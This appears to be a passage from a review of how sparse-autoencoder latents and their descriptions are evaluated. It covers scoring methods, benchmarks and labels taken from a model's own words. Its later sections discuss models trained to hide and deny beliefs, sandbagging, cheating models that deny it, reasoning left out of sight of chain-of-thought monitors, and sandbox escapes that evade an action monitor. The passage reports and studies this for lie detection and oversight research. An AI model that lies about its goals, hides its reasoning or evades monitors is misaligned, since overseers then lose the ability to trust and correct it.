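In this procedure, the scorer's predictions take the place of concept labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call such predictions pseudo-labels. Their main comparison of evaluation methods includes six studies of language models, only one of which used existing labelled data. In the other five, a language model made predictions or wrote new texts.

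The score is a non-circular test of whether a reader of the description can predict when the latent fires on similar texts, because the latent's recorded activity can contradict the predictions. But a researcher usually wants to claim that the latent responds to deception as people understand the word, and that requires the scorer's use of the word to match theirs. If one model is both explainer and scorer, it may write a vague phrase and then apply it in the intended sense, even though a person would read it differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces this risk by having Qwen and Mistral models test each other's descriptions on a separate set of articles. Two models can still share a misunderstanding, as the overlap in judge models' errors suggests.

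### What a high score leaves untested

Suppose a latent fires only on spy stories, which make up a tenth of all texts that involve deception. Given these stories, the explainer generates the description "deception". In the detection test, the scorer gets 50 texts on which the latent fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. It correctly labels all 50 spy stories as involving deception. If only one in 1,000 of the texts on which the latent doesn't fire involves deception, there is more than a 95% chance that none of the 50 random texts does, so the scorer will probably get those right too. In that case, the description has an AUROC of 1.00, even though the latent's recall for deception is 0.10.

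Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. If a researcher looks only at the pictures on which it fires, "animal" describes them as well as "pet" does. They tested 18 measures by making the concept too narrow or too broad, for example by randomly deleting half of the positive labels, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. AUROC failed, and so did correlation calculated on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones, as researchers often do in simulation.

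The formula for AUROC with wrong labels shows why AUROC can fail. If a latent perfectly detects a concept that occurs in 1% of texts, deleting half of the positive labels lowers its F1 from 1.00 to 0.67 but its AUROC only to 0.997, because the mislabeled texts make up only about 0.5% of those labeled negative.

A high score may not require the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their descriptions. Texts on which the latent fired were usually cut so that the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and said "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that used only the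 number of marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule on the few texts where it gave the wrong answer. A good way to test whether a scorer uses the descriptions is to shuffle them among the latents. Chen did this for simulation, on texts cut at random positions, and the score of one open-weight model fell from 0.194 to 0.019. That model was clearly using the descriptions, although its predictions were not very accurate.

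Scores for individual latents are also unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection of texts, stable differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on another. Averages over many latents hardly changed. A researcher who wants to rely on one latent's description should score it on several independent draws.

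### Latents from a random transformer

Researchers sometimes treat high description scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations in the usual way. (The random baselines described earlier were different, because there the language model was trained and the autoencoder was fully or partly random.)

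Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The results for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions did worse on the smallest models.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that latents from an ordinary random network score higher because the network treats the same word consistently, which lets an autoencoder learn latents for single words, such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". These latents are easy to describe, and a scorer can easily predict when they fire.

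The high scores are correct, since a latent for the word "papers" may fit its description very well. But they don't show that the model has learned anything, because the scoring compares a latent only with a description of that latent. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models. In the later layers of trained models, latents fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents also had accurate descriptions. The latents of the random models did not become more varied in later layers. A latent that fires on many different words with a common meaning is therefore much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

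The description of one latent from a random model mentions adjectives of size. In all three examples that Heap and colleagues print, the active word is "small", and in one of them the latent doesn't fire on "large". A scorer might not notice that the description is too broad, because random texts of a few dozen tokens seldom contain other size adjectives.

### Texts that fit the description but leave the latent silent

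A more demanding test is to write new texts that fit the description and see whether the latent fires on them. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a set of four. It has a language model write the texts, and compares the latent's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts.

One latent in the study responds to the expression "under one's belt", but its description is only "belt". The description does badly on this test because most texts about belts don't contain the expression. It does well when a language model judges whether natural texts fit it, presumably because the texts that activate the latent contain the word "belt".

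Puri and colleagues also checked published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average for generating texts that activated the neuron. Those neurons' strong activations were less specific to the described concept than average.

When a latent stays silent on a text written from its description, either the description is wrong or the latent is unreliable. The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, described earlier, helps to distinguish these cases because the model that writes the new texts sees only snippets on which the latent fired. In early trials, adding the description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because the descriptions were sometimes too general. Running both tests on the same latent gives a rough diagnosis:

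| Texts modelled on the latent's own examples | Texts written from the description | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | Latent fires | None found |
| Latent fires | Latent is often silent | The description |
| Latent is often silent | Latent is often silent | The latent, and perhaps the description too |

Good description scores don't guarantee high sensitivity. Across 2,061 latents, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two. Latents were also less sensitive in larger autoencoders, where they fired on an average of 85–87% of the new texts in autoencoders with a million latents, compared with 92–94% in those with about 65,000.

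A latent that passes the sensitivity test may still have a wrong description. For example, the latent for spy stories would pass if it fired on new spy stories.

### A benchmark built from descriptions

*AXBENCH* compares whole methods using texts written from descriptions. This comparison is harder to interpret than a test of a single description because the concepts come from one of the methods being compared. Wu and colleagues sampled the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in Google's autoencoders for Gemma 2. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by working each concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and it also wrote the hard negatives. The Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives.

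Methods that learn from labels had 144 training examples for each concept. The main detection results, averaged over two layers in each of two models, were:

| Method | Uses the training labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations on positives and negatives | Yes | 0.942 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Judge model that reads the text | No | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 |
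| Word-counting classifier | Yes | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | No | 0.695 |

A bad description can produce a result like the one in the last row. If the concept is "belt", GPT-4o-mini writes about leather belts and seat belts. The latent for "under one's belt" does not activate on this text, so it scores low, while the probe, trained on examples labelled for belts, scores well. The benchmark counts this as a failure of the autoencoder even if the latent detects "under one's belt" perfectly.

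The labels can test whether "belt" is a good description of this latent without circularity, because once the description is fixed, the latent has no influence on which texts count as positive. The claim that it is a good description is therefore rightly rejected. When the same labels are used to claim that sparse autoencoders detect concepts less well than probes, they depend on one of the methods being compared, because the descriptions came from the autoencoder's latents. Here, that dependence puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage.

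Bad descriptions would have to be common to explain the whole gap. If latents with bad descriptions score 0.50 and all the others score 0.917, the share of bad descriptions needed for an average of 0.695 is

$$\frac{0.917 - 0.695}{0.917 - 0.50} \approx 0.53 .$$

However, 0.917 is probably higher than a latent with an accurate description would score. Because different models wrote the positives and the ordinary negatives, a search with labels could pick a latent that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style. If accurately described latents would score 0.85, the share falls to 44%. Wu and colleagues say the autoencoders' poor results are at least partly due to the descriptions, because these often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

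*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reused ten of the benchmark's concepts and found similar results. The latents whose descriptions supplied the concepts had an average AUROC of 0.704 against all negatives and 0.693 against only the hard ones. If a latent never fires on negatives, an AUROC of 0.70 means that it fires on 40% of positives. The small difference between the two scores suggests that the main problem was latents failing to fire on positives, and that they seldom confused related concepts. Either bad descriptions or insensitive latents would cause this. The second score is also imprecise, because each concept had only two to eight hard negatives.

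The choice of concepts can also favour autoencoders. Suppose a safety team cares about 100 concepts, and an autoencoder's latents detect 60 of them with an AUROC of 0.90 and the other 40 at chance, 0.50. Its average over the team's list is 0.74. On a list drawn from accurate descriptions of its own latents, the average would be 0.90, because the list would leave out the 40 concepts that have no useful latent. *AXBENCH* can therefore underestimate autoencoders because of bad descriptions and overestimate them because of missing concepts. We can't tell from the reported 0.695 which effect is larger.

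### Replacing descriptions with users' tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Someone who asks about baseball might add the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They took tags from 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and matched them to latents of Gemma 2 9B.

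For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent fired, and counted a detection if this share was above a threshold. They then scored each pairing of a latent and a tag with a calibrated F1, which is the F1 that the latent would have if a fixed share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag. Let $r$ be the share of tagged posts that the latent detects, and $f$ the share of untagged posts that it wrongly detects. The score, at whichever threshold makes it highest, is

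$$F_1^c = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,f} .$$

They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies $f$ by 999 and so makes false alarms extremely costly. Two hypothetical latents show the effect:

| Tagged posts detected | Untagged posts detected | Score at $\pi_0 = 0.5$ | Score at $\pi_0 = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.01% | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Tags are noisy in a way that makes many correct detections look like false alarms. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a post tagged for PhDs and applications that briefly mentions Europe. A latent for Europe is right to fire on it, but the tags make this look like an error. They explain that they still chose a low $\pi_0$ because it favours high thresholds, so a post counts as a detection only if much of it is about the topic, and users are more likely to tag main topics. However, a latent can lose its correct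 tag if it often fires on posts whose writers left that tag out. The choice of $\pi_0$ may also matter less than they first thought, because ordinary F1 worked well too once they required at least 50 posts for each tag.

After matching, they filtered out latents with little apparent influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs. They tested these by steering, which here means fixing the latent at a high value while the model responds to an instruction. As in *AXBENCH*, a judge model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

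In the original benchmark, steering with latents averaged 0.165, compared with 0.615 for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. With tags from several of the forums, Jørgensen and Hansen raised the latents' score to roughly LoRA's level, but prompting was still better.

The gap between steering and prompting mostly disappeared when answers were scored only on whether they included the concept, so the gap in overall scores comes mainly from the side effects of steering. When a user asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, steering with a latent tagged "China" made the model recommend sights in Beijing. The answer got full marks for including the concept but zero for following the instruction, which made its overall score zero.

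### How much the tags explain

Besides the tags, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the method for selecting latents, used sparser autoencoders and tuned the steering strength for each latent. They present the tuning as a departure from *AXBENCH*, but Wu and colleagues write that they also chose the strength separately for each concept.

Some of these changes seem to matter little. Random latents with their original Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly in the new study as in the old one, so the improvement doesn't come from how Jørgensen and Hansen ran the steering. Making the autoencoders sparser had little effect, and filtering by influence on the output helped only modestly.

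Latents chosen by the matching procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so the new labels can't explain the whole improvement. Isolating the effect of the labels would require steering with the same latents and grading the answers separately against the old descriptions and the tags. Even that comparison would partly reflect how simple the tags are, since prompting also improved when the concepts were tags.

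*AXBENCH* offers another reason to think that selection matters. Using labels to choose latents raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. Finding a latent that better matches a given concept was therefore not enough to improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen searched over latents and tags together and kept the strongest matches, instead of starting with a given concept. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an autoencoder has a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs.

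The judge model's ratings add some uncertainty. When steered with a latent tagged for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", and the judge scored the answer zero for including the concept. Mistakes like this would make the latents look worse than they are. But Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their matching procedure to improve the judge's concept ratings on seven of the forums at one layer, which may have made those results too optimistic. The other four forums and the second layer are a fairer test. Jørgensen and Hansen also had little success steering Llama 3.1 8B, so the method may not work as well on other models.

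The people who chose the tags had never seen the latents, so using the tags to test whether a latent detects a topic is not circular. But the final comparison drops any tag without a good latent, so its list of tags still depends on the autoencoder. This favours autoencoders more than the list in *AXBENCH* does, because that list kept concepts whose latents turned out to match badly. To compare autoencoders fairly with prompting or probes, a researcher would need to choose the tags before looking at any latents and average over all of them.

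## Labels taken from the studied model's own words

A forum user can tag a question about baseball, but no outsider can tag a model's reply with what the model believed when it wrote it. Researchers who study beliefs, intentions and traits therefore often use the model's own words as labels. Whether such a label is right depends on a condition that the words themselves don't establish:

| What the model writes | What the researcher takes it to show | What has to be true |
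|---|---|---|
| An answer to a plain question, with no pressure to lie | What the model believes | It still believes this in the conversation that gets the label |
| Reasoning before its reply | What the model intends | It writes down its intention whenever it has one |
| An answer to a question about itself | Its inner state | It can observe that state and reports it honestly |

There are known cases in which each condition fails.

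### Neutral answers as a record of belief

Cooney and colleagues built the Varied Deception dataset from trivia questions, keeping a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. They took this as evidence that the model believed the correct answer. The model also answered each question after a system prompt that encouraged honesty and after one that encouraged lying. The test set has about 5,000 samples from 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the prompts that encourage lying include an instruction to stand by the lie if challenged.

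The condition is fairly safe to assume for trivia questions, because an instruction to lie is unlikely to change a model's belief about who wrote a novel. It is less safe when the prompt gives the model a character to play. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of these prompts may make the model sincerely adopt the false belief, as Gemini may have done when a prompt told it that it was Qwen. They therefore use the dataset mainly to compare detectors. If a fifth of the supposed lies were sincere, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.90. The labeling errors would also be concentrated in the role-play prompts, which would raise the score of a latent that fires on fiction and lower the score of one that fires on lies.

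Researchers don't agree on what the neutral answer has to establish. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite while making it. They say that some earlier work, including Liars' Bench, counts it as a lie if the model believes the opposite in any context. Under that broader definition, Gemini is lying when it says "I am Qwen", even if the prompt convinced it that this is true. But its activations may then look just like those for a sincere statement, so it would be a mistake to reject a "lying" latent for not activating.

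Training can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a model has learned to give wrong answers whenever a trigger phrase appears. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may represent these answers as wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. In both cases, it gives the same reply to a question without the trigger.

Labels of this kind are still in use. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on Liars' Bench to find out how much access to a model an auditor needs. Their results show how well an auditor can reproduce the dataset's labels, which is the same as detecting lies only where those labels are right.

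### Written reasoning as a record of intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. Smith and colleagues accept this reasoning as evidence when it sets out a plan to deceive. They object that a labeller who relies on reasoning has to mark every other transcript as honest, including any in which the model deceives without writing about it. Such labels can't be used to tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

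Suppose a model deceives the user in 100 transcripts but writes down its plan in only 60 of them. One latent fires on all 100, and another fires on only those 60.

| Latent | F1 with correct labels | F1 with labels from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on all deception | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Fires on written plans to deceive | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that labels taken from a model's written reasoning were sound for the models of the time, because those models could hardly carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. They expected this to change if models learned to do more without writing, hide their reasoning in code, or reason in something other than natural language.

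Models have since become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

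Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The trend will probably continue. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

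These results concern what models can do, and AISI has no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. But the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools. A rule that checks the reasoning for a plan would label these attacks as benign. Negative labels taken from reasoning are therefore becoming unreliable, though it is still a good source of positive ones.

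Labelling actions instead would also leave gaps. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

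### Self-reports

The simplest way to label a model's inner state is to ask the model, but its answer may be dishonest. In 2026, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A separate monitor detected the cheating, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Labels based on the models' own answers would have missed many more.

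A model's confession can also be false. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, and four of its answers were false confessions. One answer was that it had a hidden objective, and another was that it had no secret objective.

They asked the same questions of a version of Llama that did have a hidden goal, to exploit the biases of the models that score its answers in training. It answered three questions about this goal correctly and eight incorrectly, and it also said that it had a secret objective to take over the world. The eight denials are hard to interpret because the model may not have known about its goal, or may have known and lied, and the self-report was supposed to settle that question. The ordinary model's false confessions are clearer evidence that its self-reports are unreliable, because it had no such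 goal.

The rate of false confessions varies a lot between models. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six, while Gemma 3 27B and two open-weight OpenAI models gave none. On four further traits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in response to 17.5–20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Measuring how often a model confesses to things known to be false is therefore worthwhile before using its self-reports as labels. Llama 3.3 70B would do badly on such a check, and many existing deception datasets were built with it.

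### Beliefs that training is supposed to implant

Researchers could avoid asking a model what it believes if they could implant the belief themselves. One method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on invented documents that all treat a false claim as fact, in the hope that the model comes to believe it. Smith and colleagues began their project optimistic about this approach but decided that it doesn't avoid the problem. Training shapes what a model does, but researchers still have to find out whether the model believes the claim, using the same methods as for any other belief. They cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that the method doesn't always implant the belief and fails more often when the claim is implausible.

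Confirming that a belief exists is also harder if the model is trained to hide it, because the better the training works, the less the model's answers reveal. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may show it in its advice even if it denies knowing the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms to see how well earlier projects had dealt with this. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known unwanted behaviour in order to test detection methods.

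| Evidence that the models hold the belief | Families |
|---|---|
| Only the behaviour they were trained to show | Password Lock, Sandbagging Auditing Games, AuditBench |
| Correct behaviour with secrets or triggers absent from training, which a learned reflex might also produce | Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, Soft Trigger |
| Answers that fit the belief when it matters but nobody asks about it | Gender Secret |

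The models in the top row may not be lying. A Password Lock model imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password, and it could do this without knowing that it is holding back. Sandbagging Auditing Games says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). When a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad or the model may not have been lying.

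### Models that reason about their secrets

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. There were seven hidden behaviours. Two of the organism types believe that the user is female or male, one gets maths questions wrong on purpose if they are in English, and another invents citations in answers about AI safety. They made each organism as follows:

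1. They wrote a system prompt that describes the behaviour and tells the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and others to show where it should stop.
3. The Qwen model answered these questions, mixed with ordinary trivia, under the system prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small edits for consistency.
4. They removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited transcripts.

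When someone asks the "female" version whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this. It then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues excluded from the tests of lie detectors every transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

Cooney and colleagues had trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so the models might have learned to write such sentences without using them to decide what to say. They therefore tested the models on new kinds of question that make the belief relevant without asking about it. One asks for a French translation of a sentence about the speaker's trip to a bakery. The French sentence marks the speaker's gender, and the "female" version wrote "je suis allée", the form for a woman.

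On these tests, the version built on Qwen 3.5 treated the user as the intended gender in 60% of cases, and the one built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier organism meant to treat the user as male did so in 49% of cases. Another, meant to treat the user as female, treated the user as male in 23%. The organisms that fail at maths reasoned about failing on 94% of new maths questions.

Even a model that held the belief firmly would not score 100%, because it can answer some of the questions well without using the belief. The comparison with the older organisms also somewhat favors the new ones, because Cooney and colleagues counted an assumption about gender if it appeared in either the reply or the reasoning, and the older models write no reasoning. Still, if having a belief means that attributing it helps to predict what the model does, as Smith and colleagues propose, then success on new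 kinds of question is the right sort of evidence, since a reflex tied to the training questions would not have produced the French ending.

### Four detectors on verified lies

Three of Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on trained lies, which came from the new organisms, than on prompted lies. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on both kinds of lies, where 0.50 is chance and the prompted lies come from Varied Deception. It also includes a judge model that reads the reasoning.

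| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How likely the model is to answer yes or no to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | The written reasoning and the reply | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

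The judge's range for prompted lies comes from the two Qwen models before they were trained to lie. The other figures are medians.

The Apollo probe separated lies from honest replies better than its balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests. Its AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which worked poorly on the new lies. If the scores for lies and honest replies were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. A badly placed threshold could easily lower a latent's balanced accuracy too, which is a good reason to report both AUROC and balanced accuracy.

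The drop also has different causes for different detectors. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector were already at chance. These two detectors fail on this kind of lie whether or not training produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained organisms probably comes from the training.

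### Why the judge has an advantage

Cooney and colleagues note that the judge's 0.82 is partly due to how they chose the test transcripts. They kept only those in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the same reasoning and is instructed to look for conflicts between the studied model's reasoning and its statements.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and in 60 of them its reasoning reveals what it believes. A judge catches 54 of these 60 but only 4 of the other 40, so it detects 58% of all the lies. If the researchers discard the 40, the measured detection rate rises to 90% because the test now excludes most of the lies the judge misses.

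The judge seems to depend on written reasoning. On prompted lies from models without it, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B.

Cooney and colleagues argue that some bias of this kind is unavoidable. To label a reply as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, even though the model denies it. Any method that can show this is already a lie detector, at least in one setting. A test set of confirmed lies therefore leaves out any lie that no current method can detect.

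The probes' scores are less affected, because neither their outputs nor the activations they use influenced the labels. The labels aren't circular for a probe or a latent, but the selection of examples may still make the test too easy. Cooney and colleagues say it is unknown whether a lie that one method can detect is also easier for other methods to detect. If it is, a latent's score on confirmed lies would be higher than its score on lies in general.

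Cooney and colleagues mention active autoencoder latents as possible evidence of a belief. Interpretability researchers should be particularly careful with this kind of confirmation. If a researcher used a latent for "the user is female" to confirm that belief and then tested the same latent on the resulting labels, the test would be circular and the latent could hardly fail.

### Traits defined by what the model writes

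Self-generated labels can also define a feature instead of testing one. Persona Vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to the grading of short answers, describes the steps:

1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite, with five versions of each.
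2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100, and keep the response only if it gets at least 50 for showing the trait and 50 for coherence.
4. Average the activations over each group of responses and subtract.

If $h_l(r)$ is the average activation at layer $l$ over the tokens of response $r$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two groups of responses, the direction is

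$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{r \in D^+} h_l(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{r \in D^-} h_l(r).$$

The model under study writes all the responses, which avoids testing it on another model's text. But it writes the positive examples while following an instruction to be evil. The direction can represent an evil disposition only if acting evil on request and being evil without a request produce similar activations.

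People have checked the judge's scores, but not that assumption. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of responses and agreed with the judge on 91% of them. The judge had scored one response in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so the check didn't test agreement on responses that score near 50, where the filter's cutoff lies. Even perfect agreement would only establish that the text of the responses reads as evil to people.

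*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with stories to study emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Claude wrote the stories, in which a character feels one of 171 emotions that the text never names. The direction for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over the other stories, after removing patterns common in neutral dialogues. The instruction not to name the emotion is hard to enforce. *World Properties without World Models* used the same prompt and had to discard 493 of 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion.

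Emotion directions found from model-written stories may reflect how the writer tends to portray an emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 205,200 stories by Claude to find emotion directions in a Gemma model, and describes its results as about emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". One way to measure this influence is to change the writer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) had two models each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. If a direction changes with the writer, it partly represents the writer's style.

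Ratings by people are an outside check. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares a model's trait directions with how people rated 256 fictional characters. The researchers averaged the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B over each character's quoted dialogue and measured how well the result matched each of 385 trait directions. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.33, and none of 10,000 random shufflings of the traits produced one as high. The directions clearly carry some information about personality as people see it, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a character's ratings.

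### Predicting words or tracking beliefs

Labels taken from a model's output record that output exactly, even when its claims are false. Suppose a latent fires whenever Llama is about to claim a hidden objective. Llama's answers are the right labels for testing whether the latent predicts that claim, but they can't test whether it tracks an actual hidden objective, because ordinary Llama has none and the latent would still score perfectly.

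To tell the two kinds of latent apart, a researcher needs examples in which the words and the belief don't go together. The organism that believes the user is female can provide them:

| The user's request | Latent for "the user is female" | Latent for denying knowledge | Latent for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "I was very pleased" into French | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Do you know my gender? | Fires | Fires | Fires |
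| Do you know my age? | May fire | Fires | Silent |

The model doesn't know the user's age, so its denial is honest. Without the age question, the latent for denying knowledge and the latent for lying would have the same score. Cooney and colleagues included 80 such control questions alongside 78 about gender.

A latent that only responds to the sentence "the user is female" in the model's written reasoning could still be mistaken for one that represents the belief. The best examples for ruling this out would be replies that the belief clearly shaped even though the reasoning never mentions it. A filter that requires the belief to appear in the reasoning discards those examples.

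## Examples whose labels are known by construction

Researchers can look up which square a knight occupies in a chess game, but not what a model believed when it wrote a reply. Some studies therefore choose the labels first and build examples to match them. This solves several problems with labels, because researchers can make as many examples as they want, annotators have nothing to disagree about, and the labels don't depend on the latents. However, the examples are less like the text on which people want to use latents.

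| What researchers build | What they know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | Every direction and when it is active | A real model and real text |
| Transcripts of board games | The state of the board after each move | Language, and concepts without exact rules |
| Sentences from one template | Which names appear, and in what order | Variety |
| Photographs with one edit | Which attribute changed, with some errors | Anything a camera can't show |
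| Sentences from a grammar | Tense, voice, topic and sentiment | Natural wording |

### Activations with known ingredients

*SynthSAEBench* does without a language model altogether. A program draws 16,384 random directions $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions and generates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i + b .$$

The strength $c_i$ is zero for all but about 34 directions in an average sample. Some directions are active in a large share of samples and others in only about one in 2,000. The program also arranges 10,880 of the directions in 128 trees to imitate how concepts nest. A direction can be active only if its parent in the tree is active, just as a text can't be about golden retrievers without being about dogs. No two directions with the same parent are ever active together.

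The autoencoder receives only the activations, and after training, researchers can compare each latent with the true direction it matches best. No design recovered the directions perfectly, and the best had a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common directions. The design with the lowest reconstruction error had poor latents, so an autoencoder can do well on its training objective without learning the right features.

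### Do the usual scores track true quality?

Known directions also make it possible to test the tests. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each on these activations and measured their true quality in two ways. The first pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{m(j)}$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and averages the similarity:

$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096} \left|\,w_j \cdot d_{m(j)}\right| .$$

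The second is the F1 of each latent's firing against the true direction it tracks best.

Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether direction 1,347 is active. Other tasks combine several directions, because a concept like "the letter L" may correspond to one direction for the uppercase letter and another for the lowercase. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of autoencoders matches their ranking by true quality. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The sparse probing rows use single-direction tasks.

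| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with true F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
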